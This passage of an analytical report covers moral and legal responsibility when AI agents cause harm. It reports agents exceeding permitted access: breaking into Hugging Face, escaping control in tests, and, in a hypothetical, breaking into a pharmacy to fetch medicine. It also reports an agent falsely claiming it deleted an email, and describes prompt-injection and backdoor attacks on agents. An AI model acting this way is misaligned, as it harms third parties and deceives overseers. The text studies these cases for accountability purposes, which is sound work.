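The agents' reasoning text described the attack as unethical, which is some evidence that the models could classify it as wrong. Some readers may want to blame the agents for this reason, but the text does not show that they could suffer, which Sparrow requires for punishment, or that they were free in the sense that moral responsibility requires. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues avoid the issue by using "responsibility" only for people and institutions. This is sensible in practice, because switching off a model does not give Hugging Face an explanation or repair its machines.

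### Distributed moral responsibility

In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disabled its owner's mail program because of a conversation with an outsider. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault, but list five candidates: the outsider who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the software that allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model.

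*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes a way to deal with such networks. When the harm consists of several people's individual wrongs, it may be difficult in practice to sort out who did what, but Floridi sees no great conceptual problem. The case is harder when many small actions, none of them good or bad by itself, combine to produce a bad result, which Floridi calls a distributed moral action.

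*Faultless responsibility* by default assigns full responsibility to every causally relevant agent in the network, whatever they intended. Good reasons can override this default. The mechanism adapts three existing ideas. Backpropagation trains neural networks by sending information about an error backwards so that each connection can be adjusted. Strict liability is legal liability without fault. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

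Under the proposal, the model's trainer, the agent's developer, the owners and the manager of the care home would each be fully responsible for the missed tablets unless they could show why they should not be. None could avoid responsibility by blaming the others. If they all knew the rule in advance, each would have a reason to check the parts of the system they could influence.

The drawback is that it is unclear where the network ends. The email provider delivered the invoice and the bank made the transfer, so both were causally relevant. Who is responsible then depends almost entirely on which reasons can override the starting assumption, and lack of knowledge or control is an obvious candidate. If that reason is accepted, the traditional conditions for blame apply again, except that the people in the network now have to show that they did not meet them.

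### A tool whose model changes

Happe and colleagues test the proposal with a thought experiment. A toolmaker builds a penetration-testing agent with the best available safeguards, which stop it from attacking computers outside an agreed list. Later the user connects the tool to a different language model, or the supplier upgrades the current one. The tool has not changed, but the new model can get around the safeguards, and the agent can do things the toolmaker never intended. Happe and colleagues stipulate that the toolmaker could not reasonably have anticipated the new ability or the way around the safeguards.

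Floridi's rule makes the toolmaker fully responsible by default because it is causally relevant. Happe and colleagues object that this would backdate accountability to a time when the toolmaker lacked both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm. They conclude that the toolmaker still contributed to the harm and may have duties because of its role, but that the case for blaming it is weaker.

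This is right about blame, and Floridi's rule can allow for it by treating the toolmaker's ignorance as a reason to override the default. The toolmaker still has a duty to help investigators, warn other users and repair the tool. The rule is a good way to decide who must come forward with an explanation, but it would be unfair to treat it as a final verdict on who is guilty.

The stipulation also favors toolmakers more than real conditions do. Happe and Cito built a penetration-testing tool, cochise, and report that newer models improved its success rate by a factor of 16 to 25. Anyone who has seen such results can expect a future model to be much better at hacking, even without knowing which safeguard it will defeat. A toolmaker who lets users connect any model should therefore expect some safeguards to fail.

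The paper recommends that toolmakers test at least two models, name the exact versions, and publish what their tool can and cannot prevent. A toolmaker who did all this and warned users not to connect an untested model would have a strong excuse, unlike one who advertised the tool as safe with every model.

Responsibility also depends on who changed the model. A user who chooses to connect an untested model can answer for that choice. If the supplier upgrades the model without notice, the user may not know that anything has changed, the toolmaker has not seen the new model, and the supplier may not know that the tool exists. Each then has only part of the information needed to foresee the harm. This is the most convincing case for a responsibility gap in the example, but the supplier could make the gap much smaller by announcing upgrades and letting customers keep the old model while they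 test the new one.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having little control over what happened, and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

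Suppose the care home's agent asks the manager to approve every payment, and she approves 80 a day between other duties. The false invoice carries the supplier's name and the usual amount, the hostile text is invisible, and the approval screen does not show that the bank account is new. She clicks "approve". An investigator could later report, accurately but very misleadingly, that a human authorised the payment.

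Requiring human approval can therefore create a crumple zone as well as a safeguard. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on AI may go along with its judgement and approve destructive actions, and may also lose the skill to notice mistakes. Sparrow saw a similar problem for fighter pilots, who decide whether to fire using a computer's information about the target but may have no independent way to check it.

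A person can fairly be blamed for approving something harmful if they had the information, time and skill to judge it and the authority to refuse. If any of these was missing, investigators should turn to whoever designed the job. The OpenAI staff who let the June run continue might become a moral crumple zone, meaning they would take the blame for a failure they had little control over. How much blame they deserve depends on what information the alert contained and whether their employer had given them the authority and training to stop a test.

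Victims can make the problem worse without meaning to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the desire for a scapegoat may grow when people have no legitimate target for their anger. The resident's family may blame the manager, whom they will meet long before they meet anyone who trained the model.

### Dividing the blame for the missed tablets

Suppose that in the care-home case the owners chose the agent and gave it unrestricted access, and that the manager uses it as they instructed. Suppose also that the food supplier, who is also a victim, carelessly protected its email account with the password "food123", and that the thief guessed it and sent the false invoice from the supplier's real address. The table shows a reasonable way to divide the blame in three versions of this case.

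| Party | Known flaw | Unknown flaw | Warning ignored by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief (attacker) | Full blame | Full blame | Full blame |
| Developer | Some, if its default settings were unsafe | None for the flaw; some for unsafe default settings | Heavy |
| Owners (deployer) | Heavy | Considerable; none if they had restricted access | Considerable; none if they had restricted access |
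| Manager (user) | Little, unless she could have restricted access | Little or none | Little or none |
| Supplier (careless victim) | Some for the fraud, little for the tablets | Some for the fraud, little for the tablets | Some for the fraud, little for the tablets |

In the known-flaw version, the developer has told the owners that hidden text can hijack the agent. Sparrow's point about disclosure applies because the owners knew the risk and ran the agent anyway. But disclosure transfers responsibility only for decisions the owners could make. The developer shares the blame if it sold the agent with full access switched on and hid the settings that restrict access in a menu few customers would find.

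In the unknown-flaw version, the thief uses a technique that no careful tester had found, so the developer is not to blame for missing it. The owners have less of an excuse than they might think, because restricting access limits the damage even from undiscovered techniques. They could have seen that a thief should not be able to take everything without knowing how he would get in. If they had restricted the agent properly, only the thief and, to a small extent, the supplier would be to blame. The developer and the owners would still owe the family an explanation and help in putting things right. Whether they would also have to pay is a legal question.

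In the third version, a researcher had reported the technique five weeks earlier to the developer, which had done nothing. Cline responded to Adnan Khan's warning in much the same way. Failing to act on such a report is worse than selling an agent with a general weakness that nobody can fully repair, because the developer had a specific problem to fix and the time to fix it. The owners did not know about the technique, so their position is the same as in the unknown-flaw version.

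But if the developer promptly sent out a repair and the owners postponed installing it for a month, most of the blame, apart from the thief's, belongs to the owners. If only the manager received the message about the repair and she deleted it unread, her share of the blame depends on whether she knew that such messages mattered and had time to deal with them. Owners who made her responsible for security as well as running the home, without training or extra hours, cannot pass all the blame to her.

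The supplier's carelessness weakens its complaint about its own unpaid bill, because a better password might have prevented the fraud, but it doesn't weaken the resident's complaint. It also does little to excuse the owners, because a thief could have hidden the same instructions in a message from another address. The supplier could have foreseen that someone might send false invoices from its account, but it could hardly have foreseen that a customer's software would respond by emptying the customer's bank account.

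## Who has to answer for the harm in law?

The family of the resident who missed her heart tablets must choose a defendant, name a legal ground for their claim and prove every part of it before a court will assign blame. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so American courts mostly rely on older law about carelessness, products, contracts and hacking.

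An AI agent cannot be the defendant. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible.

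### Negligence and its four elements

Most civil claims over AI agents would probably allege negligence. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion among legal and technical experts in Washington, lists what a plaintiff generally has to prove: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

The care home clearly owes its residents a duty of care. The company that sold the agent has never dealt with them, and neither business has dealt with the pharmacy's other customers. In such cases, courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to people in the plaintiff's position.

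To prove a lack of reasonable precautions, the family has to show what a careful company would have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. The care home's $50,000 checking service would have cut the expected loss by $80,000, so by this test going without it was negligent. Hand's formula counts everybody's losses, so the home could not defend itself by counting only its own. But the family would need a credible figure for the probability of an attack, and a somewhat lower estimate would reverse the result.

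American judges do not treat common practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a court on which Hand sat held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them then. An AI developer might therefore be liable even if its safeguards were standard in the industry. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through prompts.

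Injury is easy to establish if the resident's heart fails. It is harder to establish if strangers have read a resident's medical letters but not used them, or if the supplier has gone unpaid, because American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for the exposure of private information alone or for purely financial loss.

Causation raises a different problem in each kind of case. After a hijacking, the companies will say that the thief caused the harm. A court can still hold them liable if theft was the danger they should have guarded against, but the family has to show that the missing precaution would have stopped it, and the defendants hold the logs it would need as proof. If the agent broke into the pharmacy by itself, the argument will mostly be about whether anyone could have foreseen the break-in. The Indian Express notes that such break-ins become easier to call foreseeable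 as they become more frequent.

Plaintiffs can also sue over a defective product, if an AI agent counts as one. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, but the question remains open for agents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that courts might treat its agents as products, services or something else.

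### Hacking law and the missing intent

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. It is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a civil plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorised access, and obtained information by doing so. The plaintiff must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

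A thief who hijacks an agent has the necessary intent, but nobody clearly has it when the agent acts without an attacker. The care home's manager wanted medicine by Friday, and the developer wanted to sell a useful product. Hugging Face could easily show unauthorised access, stolen information and more than $5,000 in losses, but it would still have to show that OpenAI intended to gain access. According to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

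The closest decision so far concerns the Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, that can buy things for the user on Amazon. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August.

The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's own browser then communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not.

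They also held that the CFAA covers access by a person, and that the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced". According to the law firm WSGR, a further reason was that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and a ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The ruling is narrow. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart. They left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and said that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to Cooley, they also acknowledged that a more autonomous agent, or one in more direct contact with a website's servers, might lead to a different result.

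Unlike the Assistant, OpenAI's agents had no customer asking them to visit Hugging Face, and they operated from OpenAI's own systems. If a tool cannot "access" a computer and there is no user, only the company is left to hold liable, although the plaintiff would still have to prove intent.

The ruling is awkward for the pharmacy case because the agent there had a user, the manager. A court that followed the ruling closely might find that she had "accessed" the pharmacy's computer, even though she never knew the agent had found a password. Her lack of intent should protect her, but it would leave the pharmacy without a claim under the Act. Stockopedia reports that at a hearing in June, one of the judges said the law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The panel did not need to answer that question because the shoppers in Amazon's case knew where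 they were sending the Assistant.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, expects more disputes over how much a company may do before it becomes the legally relevant actor, with inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. In Amazon's case, the appeal court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that the trial judge had let Amazon go ahead with claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads.

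### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury, that others share responsibility, or that they could not have foreseen the injury. Matthias's lift manufacturer could no longer defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the lift had made its own decision, but it could make almost the same argument by saying that nobody could have predicted the decision. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges treat this argument about foreseeability.

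The first major test may be a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. LASST cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

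One problem for LASST is the word "knowingly", since OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only afterwards. AB 316 does not help, because arguing that the company did not know is different from arguing that the AI did it. LASST can try to use the warnings OpenAI received in May and June, but knowing that agents might break in somewhere is not the same as knowing that they were inside Hugging Face.

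The other problem is LASST's own injury, since nobody broke into its computers. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group claims harm because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. Hugging Face, which suffered far more directly, is not a party to the case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

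On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on behalf of the state. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and that this made the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

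California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. A judge who considers that argument will have to weigh the benefits of a risk against its dangers to outsiders, much as moral philosophers do.

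The state accuses OpenAI of running its tests badly and describing them misleadingly. Neither claim requires it to prove that anyone at the company intended to enter Hugging Face, so both avoid the main difficulty of hacking law.

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent could mean anything from a brief escape onto the internet to an intrusion like the one in July.

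California asks for court orders, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI reportedly spends in a day on analysing the evidence. A court could find many more violations, for example by counting misleading statements separately, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to the company. It is not clear that any of this money would go to Hugging Face. Penalties go to public funds, and the surrendered profits might not cover Hugging Face's cost of rebuilding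 its machines, because OpenAI never gained that money.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and will keep working with Bonta's office. Pusateri's claim about the other laboratories may hurt OpenAI in court, because a laboratory that knew of the problem will find it harder to call a break-in unforeseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" that showed what capable agents could do without proper safeguards. OpenAI said this after the attack, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew in July, but it would count heavily against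 the company if there were a second attack.

Florida has also sued. Dickinson Wright reports that the state's attorney general named both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, and wants to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced a bill to deal directly with the problem of intent. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, operators would come under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either.

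Under the bill, the test would therefore be whether a company took reasonable care with something it knew could break in, rather than whether it meant to break in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing its agents' capabilities, because it was measuring them. Hawley says that AI companies will have "every incentive to keep their products safe" under such a law.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI, saying it could slow American technology. Another objection concerns criminal law. Experts on the panel that Keith reports warned against presuming criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful, although they noted that some existing crimes require only recklessness. Murphy has spoken of prison for the heads of AI companies, but most legal systems reserve prison for people who were at least seriously careless.

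The bill could also apply to people its sponsors do not seem to have in mind. Anyone who builds a penetration-testing agent knows that it can hack, so that developer's freedom would depend entirely on what a court later considered a "reasonable" safeguard. The care home also knowingly runs its agent, and whether it broke the law by letting the agent operate near the pharmacy would depend on what it means for an agent to cause damage "recklessly". A human is normally reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. A court would have to find some equivalent in software or, more sensibly, ask whether whoever set the software up was reckless.

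### Contracts that put the risk on customers

While legislators try to make developers liable, some developers are trying to pass the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. A care home that accepted such terms might have to bear a loss that began with a model flaw it could neither see nor repair.

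Such terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The resident and the pharmacy did not, so both can still sue the developer. But the contract can determine which company finally pays. That matters a great deal to a victim if the customer is a small care home and the developer is one of the world's richest companies, because the home may go bankrupt before it has paid anyone.

The terms may not even hold between the companies. Anthropic told investors that its contractual limits on liability may prove insufficient or unenforceable for claims about an agent's autonomous actions. It also said it is uncertain whether an agent's actions legally bind the customer who deployed it. Dickinson Wright is more confident that they do, because nearly every American state has adopted a law under which contracts made by electronic agents can be binding even if no human reviewed them. If the home's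 agent places an order, the home has probably agreed to buy.

### The European Union

EU law makes it much easier for some victims of a hijacked system to claim compensation, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under Article 7 of the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. A developer could not avoid liability for a defective product just by warning about prompt injection in the manual.

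Article 13 of the directive also bars courts from reducing the manufacturer's liability because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of an attacker exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. A resident injured by the missed tablets could recover full compensation from the maker of a defective agent, even though a thief sent the invoice and the home had given the agent too much access. The maker could try to recover part of the money from the thief or the home. A court may reduce the award only if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by neglecting to install an update, but the resident had no update to install.

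Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence might cover a wholly new attack technique, but not ordinary prompt injection, which has been public knowledge for years. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that appeared after the sale, unless the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a security update, within the manufacturer's control.

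The directive is also narrow. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't by itself cover leaked medical letters, and it wouldn't help the unpaid supplier. Hugging Face would get nothing under it, because it is a company and because OpenAI never placed its research model on the market. Such victims have to rely on other laws, mainly each country's own rules on fault. A proposed directive would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

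Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents follow a similar timetable, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

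If the Cline incident happened again to a product sold in Europe, these duties might well apply once an intruder had published the altered version. Adnan Khan's private warning nearly seven weeks earlier would not have triggered them, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The Act is also poorly suited to break-ins without an attacker, because it defines active exploitation in terms of a "malicious actor" and places the duty on the maker of the product that was broken into. Article 14 would not require a developer whose agents got into a stranger's computer to tell the stranger, although Hugging Face needed that kind of notice.

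Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct security requirement for AI. It requires developers to make high-risk AI systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter how the systems behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But an agent that pays bills and orders supplies probably does not count as high-risk, since that category mainly covers uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already need safety approval.

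The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Until Article 15 of the AI Act applies, victims claiming compensation cannot use it to obtain that presumption.

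### Strict liability, negligence and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers have to choose between negligence and strict liability, which requires no fault, and decide whether to add compulsory insurance. They usually want victims to receive compensation and companies to have a reason to be careful. They may also want to blame only people who deserve it.

Strict liability is better than negligence for compensation. The resident's family would not have to show what a careful developer would have done, or find the thief. Under negligence, they would bear the loss if everybody had been reasonably careful, or if somebody had been careless but the family could not prove it. The second danger is serious with AI agents because the defendants hold most of the evidence.

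In theory, both strict liability and negligence give companies a good reason to buy worthwhile safeguards. A home that has to pay for all the harm will buy the $50,000 service to save $80,000, and so will a home that expects a court to find it negligent otherwise. The rules differ when courts misjudge probabilities and when safeguards can't remove all the risk. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a careful company pays nothing under negligence, however much of a risky activity it carries on, whereas strict liability also gives it a reason to do less of that activity. This difference matters for prompt injection because a home can take every reasonable precaution and still leave outsiders with some risk, and only strict liability gives it a financial reason to consider whether the agent is worth that risk.

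Neither rule works well against a company that cannot pay in full. Suppose the home is strictly liable for the full $2 million but has only $300,000. The safeguard would cut its annual chance of losing everything from 5% to 1%, and its average annual loss from $15,000 to $3,000. The home would save $12,000 by spending $50,000, so it would not buy the safeguard, and the victims of an attack would go mostly uncompensated.

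Compulsory insurance could solve both problems. An insurer who covered the whole $2 million would expect to pay out $100,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. If the premium fell by the same amount, the saving would cover the cost of the service. This works only if the insurer can check that the home uses it. If every customer pays the same premium, insurance makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes.

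The panel Keith reports on discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. It requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance, makes the whole industry contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, and limits total liability. The experts thought AI risks would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

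A rough calculation shows why shared weaknesses worry insurers. If 10,000 care homes each had an independent 1% chance a year of an attack that cost $2 million, an insurer would pay for about 100 attacks a year, or $200 million, and could collect that in premiums. If they all used the same model, and a single flaw led to attacks on all of them in one year out of a hundred, the average yearly cost would still be $200 million. But the insurer would pay nothing for decades and then owe $20 billion at once, which few insurers could pay. A government might have to guarantee the rest, as it does in effect when it limits the liability of a nuclear plant, and taxpayers would then carry part of the developers' risk.

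Negligence is fairer than strict liability in that a court finds a defendant negligent only if it thinks the defendant fell below a reasonable standard, while a company that pays under strict liability may have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to reserve prison and public condemnation for people who were at fault, but a weaker reason to oppose strict liability for compensation. A developer that profits from exposing strangers to a known risk can fairly be asked to pay when that risk causes harm, because otherwise the injured stranger bears the loss.

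The best combination is probably strict liability for injuries and intrusions that third parties suffer, insurance for companies too small to pay for them, and punishment only for those at fault. Developers and deployers would have to share the cost according to what each controlled, so that deployers have a reason to limit what their agents can reach and developers have a reason to build models that resist hidden instructions. There is no good evidence yet on how any of these rules affects AI companies, so the case rests on theory and on experience with other dangerous products.

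### Where liability and blame separate

Legislators can close a gap in liability by deciding who pays, but that does not make the payer guilty. A developer that compensates the victim of an unforeseeable attack is not admitting wrongdoing.

People can also deserve blame without being legally liable. Two developers might test dangerous models behind equally poor isolation, but only one developer's agent might escape and cause harm. Most people would think both developers equally careless, but a negligence claim requires an injury, so only one would have to pay damages. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI asks the court to act on the danger created by the testing as well as the harm already done. If the court agreed, the law would come closer to judging the carelessness itself.

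A wrong can also go unaddressed in law because nobody sues. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to, and the users whose credentials the agents used may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Bonta can act without those users, but he represents the state's interests and might accept a settlement that does nothing for them.

Victims who mainly want an explanation may get more from a lawsuit than from any payment, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But many cases settle before the evidence becomes public, and the company often pays without admitting anything. The resident's family might then receive a fair sum for the missed tablets and still not know why the agent opened the invoice, or who decided that it could empty the account.

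## What can trust in an autonomous system rest on if it may be compromised?

A lawsuit may compensate people after an AI agent has harmed them, but the care home has to decide beforehand how far to depend on the agent. The home's residents and suppliers also depend on the agent, whether or not they know it exists. In everyday speech, this dependence would be called trust. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and distinguishing trust from dependence helps to show what could justify depending on a system that an outsider may have taken over.

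### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Relying on people means counting on what they will do, whether from habit, fear or any other motive, while trusting them means counting on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours told the time by him. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others they no longer trust. After a poisoning at the local shop, customers may still buy food there because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

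On Baier's account, one person trusts another with something valuable and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. This makes the first person vulnerable, because anyone in a position to look after something can also damage it. The discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means well, because decorating isn't part of his job. The care home's agent likewise went beyond its job when it broke into the pharmacy to get the medicines on time.

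According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree on what that factor is. Baier says it is goodwill, but her critics point out that people often trust strangers without assuming goodwill. Some philosophers propose a moral commitment instead, or an interest in maintaining the relationship. Others hold that trusting people simply means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, which makes trust hard to distinguish from reliance.

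### Can anyone trust an AI system?

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake. In Ryan's analysis, people who trust someone are confident that the person will do something, believe the person is competent to do it, and are vulnerable if it isn't done. They also expect the person to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, and may feel betrayed by a failure. An AI system can meet the first three conditions, but it can't betray anyone, because it has no feelings towards the people who depend on it and is not a proper object of blame. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

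*Keep trusting!* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) accepts that present AI systems have no motives or moral obligations. It proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a shared core, and using "trustworthy AI" to capture the ethically important choices in how people design and use a system. On this view, an agent that paid every bill on time but sold residents' letters to advertisers would be reliable but not trustworthy. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) adds that objections like Ryan's make two unjustified assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether talk of trusting AI is literal.

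Much of this dispute is about words, since neither side claims that current systems have goodwill. Ryan has a more important, practical worry that calling an AI system trustworthy will divert responsibility from the people who build and use it. He does not object to trusting those people. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms but can trust the company to deal with fraud. The care home likewise needs technical evidence that the agent will resist a hidden instruction, and separate evidence that the developer is honest enough to admit to a flaw.

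### Why a good record proves little about security

Suppose the care home's agent has handled 1,000 invoices without a mistake. That record is strong evidence of competence. If the agent got 1% of invoices wrong on average, the chance of it would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the agent got only 0.1% wrong, the chance would be about 37%.

The same record says nothing about whether someone has planted a backdoor that responds to a pattern the agent has not yet met. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

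P(backdoor | record) = P(record | backdoor) × P(backdoor) / P(record)

A backdoored agent would handle those 1,000 invoices as well as a clean one, so P(record | backdoor) equals P(record). The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the probability of a backdoor is the same as it was before the first invoice.

Prompt injection raises a similar problem, because an agent's handling of a thousand legitimate invoices reveals little about how it will handle one that contains malicious instructions. RSIS's *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025) describes researchers who hid instructions in a calendar invitation and caused an AI assistant to open shutters and access files without the user's consent. A user could have received sensible answers from such an assistant for months without learning that this was possible.

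A hijacked agent can also keep writing in its usual polite style, so the hijacker doesn't have to imitate it the way a human impostor has to imitate the person they replace. The agent's own account of its work may be false too. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox.

Deliberate attack tests are better evidence than ordinary use because they include hostile inputs, but nobody can test every input an attacker might devise. A good record can even add to the danger. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave* that users are more likely to trust a model too much if it is nearly always right, so they may miss a rare but very damaging falsehood.

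### Monitored reliance instead of trust

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019) that trust in AI for security work is unjustified. They were writing about AI that defends computer networks, but an agent that reads invoices has many of the same weaknesses.

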